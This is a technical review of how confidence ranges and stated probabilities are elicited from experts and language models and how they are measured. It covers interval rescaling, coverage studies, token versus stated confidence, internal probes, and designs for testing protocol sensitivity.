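Some protocols for eliciting expert judgment use a four-step question, in which the respondent both produces a range and evaluates it. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then say how likely the range is to contain the true value. Hudson, Brookes and Ward (2017), in *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia*, used it to ask rangers, biosecurity officers and other local people how many illegal fishing boats arrived each year.

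Respondents choose different confidence levels, so the evaluator has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. With a best guess $B$, bounds $L$ and $U$, stated confidence $C$ and a target level $S$, the new bounds are:

$$L' = B - (B-L)\,\frac{S}{C} \qquad\qquad U' = B + (U-B)\,\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose an expert's best guess is 50, and the expert is 60% confident that the true value lies between 40 and 70. To get an 80% range, the evaluator multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 37 to 77. The equations printed in the rabies paper invert this ratio, which would shrink the range to between 42.5 and 65.

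The formula assumes that confidence rises in proportion to the range's width. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, going from 60% to 80% confidence requires multiplying the width by 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the range should be about 35 to 80. Rescaling can also produce impossible values. For example, a best guess of 10% with a lower bound of 2% and 50% confidence gives a lower bound of −2.8% when rescaled to 80% confidence.

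Advocates of the method usually ask for the bounds before the best guess, so that people consider extreme cases before settling on a figure. Mandel and colleagues tested this order in three experiments with 550 people in total. Everyone answered all four questions about percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, but half gave their best guess first and half gave it last. Order had no significant effect on the accuracy of the best guess in eight of nine tests. It also had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or their calibration.

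These results don't rule out that asking for the best guess last slightly improves accuracy. The average error was lower in that order in all nine comparisons, and the overall difference was 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points in each experiment. But errors averaged about 20 points in either order, so a gain of that size would matter little.

People were also still overprecise when they chose their own confidence level. Their confidence averaged 73% to 76%, so their ranges needed only slight widening on average to reach 80%, and the rescaled ranges contained the true value just 62% to 67% of the time. This fits the idea that evaluating a range helps less when people have just produced it themselves. The experiments did not include a group asked directly for 80% ranges, so they can't show whether the four-step question works better than that.

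### How often language models' ranges contain the truth

One expert's coverage is hard to measure because experts rarely answer more than 20 test questions. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) shows that tests with so few questions have little power to identify a well-calibrated expert. If a perfectly calibrated expert gives ten 80% ranges, exactly eight will contain the true value only 30% of the time. Models can answer hundreds of questions, so their coverage is much easier to estimate.

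Three papers have tested the ranges models give on different kinds of question. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, as ranges in whole powers of ten. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for statistics about health, personality and jobs. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 1,000 forecasting questions drawn from the news and let the models search a fixed collection of articles.

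| Study | Models | Stated confidence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Eleven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 62% to 79% |

Every model gave ranges that were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with ranges that contained the true value 79% of the time, and newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same developer. Stronger models released since then may do better. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but under 65% of those above 100,000.

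Wording may partly explain the very low coverage that Hobor and colleagues found. Their sample prompt asks for a "95% confidence interval", which in statistics usually describes sampling error. That error is small in a large survey, so a model that read the request this way would give a narrow range even if it was unsure of the figure. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) told models to express uncertainty about the population figure. On health and job statistics, the best models' estimates were within two standard deviations of the true value over 80% of the time. The ideal for a bell curve is about 95%. The questions and models differed, so this comparison only suggests that wording matters. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by asking for a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

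Stating a confidence level in the prompt helps. When Qin and Andriushchenko specified the 90% level, coverage rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models' interval scores also improved, so the higher coverage outweighed any extra width.

Models adjust their ranges too little when asked for a different confidence level. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. Larger models widened their ranges when Qin and Andriushchenko raised the level from 80% to 95%, but not enough, so their coverage fell further below the requested level. People show a similar pattern. According to Mandel and colleagues, Budescu and Du (2007) found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide.

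Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only a random slice of the possibilities each time it answers. If the slice holds a share $\beta$ of the total probability, a range that covers $1-\alpha$ of the slice has a true coverage of:

$$\beta\,(1-\alpha)$$

Coverage of 65% at the 99% level implies a slice of about 66%. Under the theory, coverage at the 90% level should then be about 59%, giving a nearly flat line, roughly as observed. The theory resembles the explanation based on remembered cases in people. It fits the results, but the experiment did not test whether models work this way.

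More reasoning does not reliably raise coverage. In the forecasting study, higher reasoning effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but did not help GPT-5.1. Higher reasoning effort had no significant effect on coverage across the models that Hobor and colleagues tested.

Correcting the ranges afterwards works better. In conformal prediction, the evaluator uses questions with known answers to find out how much wider the ranges need to be. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the stated range and took a high percentile of the results, $\hat q$. For a new best guess $\hat y$ with a range from $l$ to $u$, the corrected range is:

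$$\hat y \pm \hat q\,(u-l)$$

This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the graded ones, and small samples make the correction crude. The researchers had at most about 30 graded questions for each combination of model, effort level and dataset. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the formula sets $\hat q$ to the largest relative error.

### Whether the format matters for models

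The few tests of answer format in models give mixed results. Renda and colleagues asked o4-mini and GPT-4o to describe their uncertainty as the parameters of a distribution, as five percentiles, or as a mean and standard deviation. The format made no important difference to accuracy or calibration. In all three formats the model describes a whole distribution, so the test does not show how any of them compares with asking only for a range.

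Epstein and colleagues found a larger difference when they used token probabilities. They had GPT-4o mini answer with a single power of ten, read the probability of each possible answer, and built a range from the most likely ones. Haran's method is similar but asks for the probabilities directly. The token-based ranges contained the true answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the 90%, 95% and 99% confidence levels, compared with about 60% for the ranges the model wrote. They were also wider, and their interval score was worse at the 90% level but better at the other two.

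Asking for several estimates doesn't reliably help. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) compared a single number with five estimates, each weighted by how likely the model thought it was. Asked for one number, GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance that a keen birdwatcher was both a truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club at 2%. Its five estimates ran from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. Across 45 planned tests on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, only one confirmed effect was larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

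A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average the same five estimates, instead of averaging them equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The increase in error therefore came from asking for weights, which changed the estimates. These tests measured the error in a single final figure, so they don't show whether the five estimates would make a better range.

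### Lower and upper probabilities

A model can give a range, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single probability. Someone who knows two teams are evenly matched and someone who has never heard of either might both give the first team a 50% chance of winning. If asked for ranges, the first person could answer 48% to 52% and the second 10% to 90%. A wider range means the person is less able to justify a single figure.

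Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask models for the smallest probability they consider plausible for an answer and the largest they consider defensible. The lower probabilities of all candidate answers must add up to no more than 1. For a single answer, the gap between the two figures measures the imprecision. For a set of candidates, the researchers use an upper limit on it:

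$$1 - \sum_y \underline{p}(y)$$

Here $\underline{p}(y)$ is the lower probability of answer $y$. If three candidates have lower probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the remaining 0.4 is uncommitted.

In one experiment, GPT-5 mini had to infer a letter-substitution rule from examples. As it saw more examples, it made fewer errors and its probability ranges became less imprecise, but the uncertainty implied by its ordinary stated confidence stayed too high. Randomly varying the capitalization in the examples, which made several outputs acceptable, raised the uncertainty implied by stated confidence but barely affected imprecision. Measuring imprecision therefore seems to separate missing knowledge from ambiguity, at least in this artificial task.

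The gains on real questions were smaller and depended on the model. On three sets of unambiguous questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.67–0.73 with ordinary stated confidence to 0.71–0.79 with ranges. GPT-5's changed by at most 0.013, and fell slightly in one set. Part of Gemini's gain may come from considering several answers, because asking for its four best guesses with probabilities also raised its AUROC in all three sets.

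Checking a probability range, like checking a single probability, takes many answers. An evaluator could collect all the answers to which a model gave a range of 60% to 80% and check whether the share that were correct falls within that range. But a model that always gave 0% to 100% would also pass this test, so the evaluator also needs to check whether the width of the range is useful, for example whether it predicts errors.

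### Human effects that remain untested in models

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models become less overconfident when they evaluate ranges instead of producing them, give each bound separately, answer the four-step question, or give their best guess at a different point. Haran's method in its original form, with stated probabilities for every interval and a check of coverage, also seems untested on language models. These formats have sometimes helped people, but an evaluator has no evidence yet that they will help a model.

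A simple test could compare how well a model judges ranges with how well it produces them. A researcher would ask the model for 90% ranges on several hundred questions with known answers, then open a new conversation for each range and ask how likely it is to contain the true value, without saying where the range came from. If 70% of the ranges contain the true value, the average answer should be close to 70%. Adding some wider and narrower ranges would show whether the model gives the same figure every time. Repeating the question in the original conversation would show whether the model, like the people in Mandel's experiments, remains overconfident about ranges it has just produced.

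## Checking stated confidence against other signals

Stated confidence depends on when the evaluator asks, what the model has read, and the wording and format of the request. For a steadier reference, an evaluator can compare stated confidence with token confidence, what the model does next, or the network's internal activity. These comparisons also provide evidence about whether the model has a stable estimate of its own accuracy that its reports could distort.

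### Two explanations for changing reports

Suppose a model does hold an estimate $\theta_i$ of the chance that answer $i$ is right, and the protocol $p$ affects only how it reports that estimate:

$$c_{ip} = f_p(\theta_i) + \varepsilon_{ip}$$

Here $c_{ip}$ is the reported confidence, $\varepsilon_{ip}$ is random variation, and $f_p$ is a distortion that never turns a higher estimate into a lower report. One protocol might push every number towards 95 and another might spread the numbers out, but apart from ties and noise, both would rank the answers in the same order. The estimate should also exist before anyone asks for it, so researchers should be able to find it in the model's internal activity and change the report by altering that estimate.

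The alternative is that the model forms a judgment when asked, using cues such as the difficulty of the question, the familiarity of the answer, or how confident people usually sound in similar text. Tourangeau and colleagues explained survey answers similarly. If this is also true of models, rewording the request can change which answers the model ranks as more certain, as well as raise or lower its confidence ratings. The model's internal activity before the request should then contain the cues but no finished estimate.

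### Token confidence depends on the prompt too

Researchers often compare stated confidence with token confidence and ask which is better calibrated. Kim and Kang tested whether the result depends on where they read the token probabilities. They gave their five small open models questions from four datasets, for 20 model-dataset combinations with 734 to 1,155 answers each. One prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token confidence.

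| Average over 20 combinations | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after a bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Size of the gap between stated and token confidence, bare question | 0.304 | 0.145 |
| Shift in that gap when the text changed | 0.287 | 0.189 |

On average, stated confidence was the better guide to which answers were right after a bare question, while token confidence was better after the original prompt. The gap between the two signals shifted by about as much as its own size. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations on each measure, counting only cases where the 95% intervals ruled out a tie in both contexts.

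The average ECE of token confidence hardly changed because large shifts in opposite directions canceled out. Token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after a bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The original prompt therefore gave better calibration than the bare question in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none with accuracy below 50%.

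AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, so the prompt changed how the answers ranked as well as raising the numbers. Most of the rise came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which lifted average AUROC from 0.611 to 0.719. Adding the rest of the output template raised it to 0.759, and adding the request for a probability left it at 0.757. The short-guess instruction probably helped because a model given only the question may start a full sentence, so the probability of a two-word answer partly measures whether the model would reply in two words. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Both prompts in that format asked for a single letter, and the average shift in ECE was only 0.027 in four of the five models, although Qwen3.5-9B still shifted by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets.

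The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and smaller in base models. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or models that reason before answering. Their result rules out token confidence as a neutral standard for checking stated confidence. But it isn't evidence against the model having a stable estimate of whether its answer is correct, because token confidence measures the probability of a string of text.

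### The same answer in different words

In a second test, Kim and Kang supplied the answer themselves and had the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave 0.114 more confidence to the main form than to the first listed alternative, though both were correct. The main form was also much closer to what the models would have written, matching 77% of their own correct answers, compared with 18% for the alternative.

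Stated confidence was on average only 0.056 higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The right answer scored lower in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%, so it scored higher about 55% of the time if ties count as half. Over all questions, the models' stated confidence in their own answers had an AUROC of 0.702. These models therefore seem better at judging which questions are hard than which answers are right, much as the ADVICE study found. They did take some account of the answer, since they gave an answer taken from a different question an average confidence of only 0.183.

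When a model got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much confidence as the correct answer. The prompt did not name the answer's source, so this preference may come from the answer's familiarity, unlike ownership bias, which depends on whose turn the answer appears in.

Kim and Kang turned their results into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token confidence. The last column gives the finding behind each item.

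| Choice | What to report | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that produced the answer | Its text and the sampling settings | After the original prompt, the answer it produced scored 0.187 higher than the same model's answer from another prompt; after a bare question, the two scored about the same |
| Answer scored | That token confidence and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the answer key's wording instead moved the ECE gap by 0.224 after the original prompt |
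| Text before the answer | The full prompt, the chat template and where the answer starts | The ECE gap moved by 0.287 |
| Combining token probabilities | The formula, such as a geometric mean or the first token only | The ECE gap moved by 0.054 to 0.060 |
| Grading | The rule for a correct answer and the answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the ECE gap by 0.181 after a bare question and 0.005 after the original prompt |
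| Measures | A ranking measure such as AUROC beside ECE | The ECE result depended on accuracy |
| ECE method | The estimator and its bins | The gap moved by 0.027 or less |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the gap, with a winner named only where the intervals in both contexts exclude zero | This rule cut the number of AUROC flips from 13 to 8 |
| Supplied answers | Their source and exact wording | Confidence differed by 0.114 between two correct forms |

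They recommend measuring token confidence in the context where a system will use it. If a model scores its own answer to decide whether to show it, that context is the prompt that produced the answer. A threshold chosen with that prompt won't suit answers that came from elsewhere, because they get lower token confidence even when they are just as good.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

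Another check is the model's behavior. If a confidence signal reflects something the model uses, the signal should predict when the model declines to answer, and changing it should change that decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 four-option factual questions with no way to pass. The researchers recorded its token confidence, which they adjusted to match accuracy on other questions, and asked for its stated confidence in a separate call. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Token confidence from the first phase predicted whether it would abstain far better than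 the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant documents did. A rise of 0.1 in token confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But token confidence left most of the variation in abstaining unexplained, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.11 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

In the third phase, the researchers intervened on Gemma's internal activity. They compared its activity on 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining with its activity on 25 where it barely did. They then added the difference to the activity on new questions, a technique called activation steering. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting.

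The size of that swing is good evidence that the steered direction controls abstention. It is less certain that the direction represents confidence, because the 50 questions differed in how close Gemma was to abstaining, so the direction may partly encode abstention itself. The study attributes 67.1% of the effect to a redistribution of confidence and 26.2% to a change in the decision rule. But it measures redistribution by how much the best answer's probability rose relative to that of the abstain option. Gemma chose the most probable option, so this measure is close to the outcome it is supposed to explain.

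In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it as instructed. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46% even when its confidence was 80%. The prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one with the highest abstention rate. An evaluator who had stopped at the first prompt would have concluded that Gemma could not follow a threshold.

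Stated confidence and token confidence correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, yet each helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for the other. Stated confidence helped even though it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that a model's stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later show its answer to a user than whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token confidence predicted both about equally well.

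Stated confidence could predict the choice better even if it measured only correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 70%, its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, whether they were honest estimates of accuracy or poor ones. The study therefore removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with token confidence, using two datasets and the four models tested without reasoning. If the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should not have helped predict either the choice or correctness.

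| What remained after removing the shared part | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for the later choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, given as a label | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted the choice in all eight combinations but did not predict correctness. The study concludes that stated confidence largely reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. This conclusion depends on token confidence being a good measure of the evidence for an answer, as it was in these four models. It was not a good measure in the reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence did in four of the seven combinations with data on both. The gap between predicting choice and predicting correctness also appeared in the reasoning models, but the evidence about its cause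 is weaker there.

Both studies found that stated confidence contains information about abstention that token confidence lacks. The first describes this information as part of a richer sense of confidence, while the second describes it as mainly a disposition to stand by the answer. The second description fits the data better, because the extra information did not help to identify right answers. The studies share a lead author, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, and a set of test questions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

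### Looking for an estimate inside the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, also led by Kumaran, most directly tests whether a model has judged its confidence before being asked. The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B a question and its own answer, then a line break, then instructions for rating its confidence. Later text cannot change the model's activity at the line break, so if the model judges its confidence only when asked, that activity should contain nothing that works as a confidence rating.

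The researchers replaced the activity at the line break in a question with a high rating with the activity from a question with a low one. The high rating fell, although its question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised ratings, and swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. Swaps at the next position in the text, used as a control, showed no such pattern.

The researchers also blocked parts of the network from reading earlier text. With a short prompt, preventing the final position from reading the question and answer changed the first digit of about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while preventing it from reading the line break changed about 21%. Most ratings therefore kept their first digit even when the final position could not read the place where the confidence signal was supposedly stored. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break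 had no effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to the words in between. The researchers therefore describe retrieving a stored signal as the main route, but not the only one. They found similar results in Qwen2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Researchers often study what a model stores by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from the model's internal activity. In Gemma 3, a probe at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. The stored signal therefore contains more than information about token probabilities.

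In the commitment study, Gemma 4 31B's activity just after an answer predicted whether it would later withhold that answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Probes reading this activity, before the model had seen any option to withhold, reached an AUROC of 0.94 for the later choice and only 0.66 for correctness. The two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions, so the activity could change along one without changing much along the other. Steering the model along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was separate from token confidence changed how often it withheld its answers, mostly by making it withhold more.

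In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied how a model turns its internal activity into a confidence rating. They had two models with 3 billion parameters answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They selected wrong answers where substituting the correct answer sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers, then traced which parts of the network produced the difference. A small set of parts in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the difference.

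Weakening the ten most important parts cut Qwen2.5-3B's expected calibration error (ECE) on one dataset from 0.492 to 0.111, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.570 to 0.020. This supports the claim that these parts inflate confidence, but weakening them is not obviously a better correction than fitting a simple curve to graded answers, which brought Llama's ECE down to 0.008. Llama's Brier score was better when the parts were weakened less (0.146 against 0.161), so the strongest correction probably removed some useful information along with the bias.

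The researchers then repeated the search on Qwen with three other wordings of the confidence question.

| Confidence question | Top ten parts shared with the original | Average effect of substituting the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −7.07 |
| "How certain are you that it is correct?" | 8 | −10.63 |
| "On a scale from 0 to 100, how sure are you?" | 7 | −3.75 |
| "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?" | 6 | −3.35 |

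The effect is the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, measured in the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities. Mostly the same parts of the model were active under every wording, but the same change of answer had three times the effect under one wording as under another. This is roughly what we would expect if the mechanism were stable and the wording distorted its output. However, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mechanism depends on the answer the model has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. Substituting a plausible wrong answer lowered the preference for high numbers almost as much as substituting the right one (−7.71 against −8.50), and an unrelated phrase lowered it slightly more than either (−8.68). The wording test covers one small model and one dataset.

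### Why probes need their own checks

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on small Qwen2.5 models' activity before they answered, to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions the probes worked almost from the first layers, but the early signal may reflect the question's topic rather than whether the model knew the answer. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, a classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where the probe first succeeded.

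Pooling results can also make signals appear to agree. In the same study, stated confidence and the probes' output correlated at 0.086. After the researchers calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and dataset, the pooled correlation was 0.83. Calibration had moved both signals towards the average accuracy in each combination, so the correlation mainly reflected which datasets were hard. Agreement between signals is therefore useful only if it holds within a dataset.

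A probe trained on a model's first answers can stop tracking correctness as the conversation continues. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to recognize Qwen2.5-7B's correct first answers, then kept it fixed while a simulated user asked again, agreed, or proposed another answer. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer, but it also rose on 79 of 80 questions when the model repeated a wrong one, so it was tracking the answer's persistence rather than its correctness. On questions held out from the probe's training, the pattern was clear only for this model, with some support from Llama-3-8B.

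In the same conversations, stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when accuracy held steady or rose, while a version of token confidence often rose. P(True) hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer, and it fell by an average of 0.85 when the model gave up a right answer for that wrong one. Tran argues that signals can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence if they respond to different things and conflict within the same conversation.

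The signals can't all be good measures of a single estimate, but there could still be one that some of them measure badly. The probes in Gemma 4 are stronger evidence against a single estimate, because they detected two separate signals in the same activity. Tran also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular.

### A stored state and a constructed report

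Neither explanation, in its simple form, fits all of these results. The swap experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model forms its judgment only when asked. If the model instead had a single estimate that the way of asking distorted, different formats should still rank answers in roughly the same order. Ghosh and colleagues found that reports in different formats barely agreed in the small models they tested, though Xia and colleagues found better agreement across prompts in larger ones.

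The evidence best supports the view that the model stores several signals as it answers, including one about correctness and a stronger one about commitment, and that the request affects how it combines them into a report. Rewording the request could then change how the answers rank by reported confidence, even if the stored signals stayed the same. This is an interpretation of separate experiments on different models, and nobody has tested it directly yet.

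The swap experiment could test this if a researcher made the same swaps under several wordings and compared how far each report moved. When the confidence question comes after the answer, the activity at the line break is identical under every wording, so any difference between the reports must arise later. If the reports all draw on one stored estimate, the swaps that raise confidence most under one wording should also raise it most under the others. If the weight of each stored signal depends on the wording, a swap that mainly changes the commitment signal would move some reports much more than others.

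## Measuring how much the protocol matters

Protocol sensitivity is how much a model's confidence reports, or the conclusions drawn from them, change when only the protocol changes. An evaluator can measure it without knowing how the model produces the reports. The evaluator has to compare results across protocols and across repeated runs of the same protocol, because a model may give different numbers when asked the same thing twice.

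### Three designs

In a split-ballot design, the evaluator assigns each question at random to one protocol. In a within-item design, the evaluator puts every question through every protocol and compares the reports question by question. A factorial design varies several features at once, such as wording and format, and tests their combinations.

Unlike Gallup's respondents, a model without memory between conversations can face the same question under both protocols, so differences in difficulty between two sets of questions no longer matter. If $A$ and $B$ are the reports on $n$ questions under two protocols, the variance of the average difference is:

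$$\text{Var}(\bar{A}-\bar{B}) = \frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when the same answers get higher confidence under both protocols, and subtracting it makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for comparing two protocols on one model. A split ballot is still the right design for a product whose memory the evaluator can't switch off.

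Opening a new conversation for each protocol doesn't prevent carry-over between questions within that conversation. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) tested eight combinations of prompt type, learning strategy and model, restarting the browser before each one to prevent carry-over. But it sent the items in batches of up to 100, so items in the same batch could still have affected one another.

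A factorial design shows whether the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose an instruction to be cautious lowers average confidence from 88 to 80 when the model writes a number, but only from 76 to 75 when it picks a label. An evaluator who tested the instruction only with numbers would greatly overestimate its effect on labels. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) runs every combination of prompt components and estimates their effects together.

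The number of combinations grows quickly. Three wordings, three formats, two positions for the answer and two system prompts make 36 protocols, or 28,800 requests for 400 questions asked twice each. Instead of testing them all, the evaluator can test a balanced sample in which each feature appears about equally often. *TCARD* (2026) had 455 possible prompts, each with three of 15 optional components, and tested only 21 of them per design, always on the same 200 mathematics problems. A sample this small can estimate the average effect of each component, but not most interactions between components.

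### A procedure

1. Write down the claim under test and the smallest change in confidence that would matter to it.
2. Generate each answer once, grade it and store it. Ask for confidence in the stored answer under every protocol.
3. List the features to vary, and mark any that change the event or the information the model has. Analyze those separately.
4. Cross the remaining features, or test a balanced sample of the combinations.
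5. Put each request in a new conversation and run all the requests in random order.
6. Repeat every combination of question and protocol at least twice, with the same settings.
7. Fix the main outcome, the decision threshold and the treatment of unusable replies before looking at the results.

Storing the answers prevents a change of protocol from changing the task. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small models 524 trivia questions and requested confidence either as a percentage or as one of ten labels. Accuracy was 59% to 76% with percentages, but below 5% with labels for five of the seven models. The instruction in the label prompt was to rate "the answer above", which the models had not yet given, so they may often have picked a label without answering. We would therefore learn little about the formats by comparing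 confidence between the two conditions.

Some protocols, such as those that ask for confidence before or together with the answer, can't use stored answers. The evaluator can then record which answers changed and compare confidence separately on those that didn't. The unchanged answers will tend to be to easier questions, so the result may not hold for the rest.

Randomizing the order of requests matters even for a model without memory, because the provider may update the model during the test. If all the requests for one protocol ran before the update and all those for the other ran after it, the evaluator would mistake the effect of the update for an effect of the protocol.

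Fixing the analysis in advance guards against choosing a flattering protocol. Suppose equivalent protocols give average confidence levels with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a developer of an overconfident model tries ten of them and reports the lowest, the published figure will be about 6 points below the typical one, even though the model has not improved. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) uses the same calculation to estimate how much a developer can gain by submitting many variants to a leaderboard and publishing only the best.

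### Why repeats are necessary

Identical requests can produce different replies even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is sometimes enough to change a word.

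*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that about 24% of GPT-4o mini's runs at temperature zero gave distinct outputs when the prompt was identical, and 57% did when the prompt changed slightly. Without the 24% baseline, a reader would attribute the whole 57% to the change of prompt. Token confidence also varies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation in token probabilities was negligible near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

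Setting the temperature to zero can also exaggerate a protocol effect. Suppose a model writes 95 in 55% of runs and 70 in the other 45%, and a paraphrase reverses those shares. Its average confidence falls by 2.5 points, from 83.75 to 81.25. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, so it would write 95 under one wording and 70 under the other, a fall of 25 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature.

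Each repeated request also has to generate a new reply. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied AI models that grade other models' answers. At first, 99.8% of repeated requests returned a stored copy of the earlier reply, which made the graders look perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers.

### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. An evaluator stores a model's answers to 400 questions and asks for its confidence in each answer under two protocols. The average is 88 under protocol A and 80 under protocol B. The evaluator subtracts one report from the other for each question, and the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average difference, and the 95% interval for the shift, are:

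$$\text{SE} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{400}} = 1 \qquad\qquad 8 \pm 1.96 \times 1 \approx 6 \text{ to } 10 \text{ points}$$

The shift is therefore clearly larger than zero. If confidence also had a standard deviation of 20 under each protocol, a split ballot with 200 questions per protocol would have a standard error of 2, and the interval would run from 4 to 12. A split ballot needs half as many requests per question, but even with 400 different questions for each protocol, its standard error would be 1.4.

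The system sends answers with confidence below 80 to a human reviewer. Changing the protocol moves 36 answers across that threshold, which is 9% of decisions (95% interval about 6% to 12%). Some of them would have crossed even if the same protocol had been repeated, because reported confidence varies randomly. This variation tends to cancel out in an average shift, but it adds to the number of crossings because crossings in both directions are counted. Suppose that repeating protocol A word for word moves 14 answers across the threshold, seven in each direction, while switching to protocol B moves 33 down and three up. Random variation could explain some of the 36 crossings, but not why so many more answers moved down than up.

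The standard error is valid only if the questions are independent. If they came from 100 passages with four questions each, and the protocol shifted all four by the same amount, the evaluator would have only 100 independent observations and a standard error of 2. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

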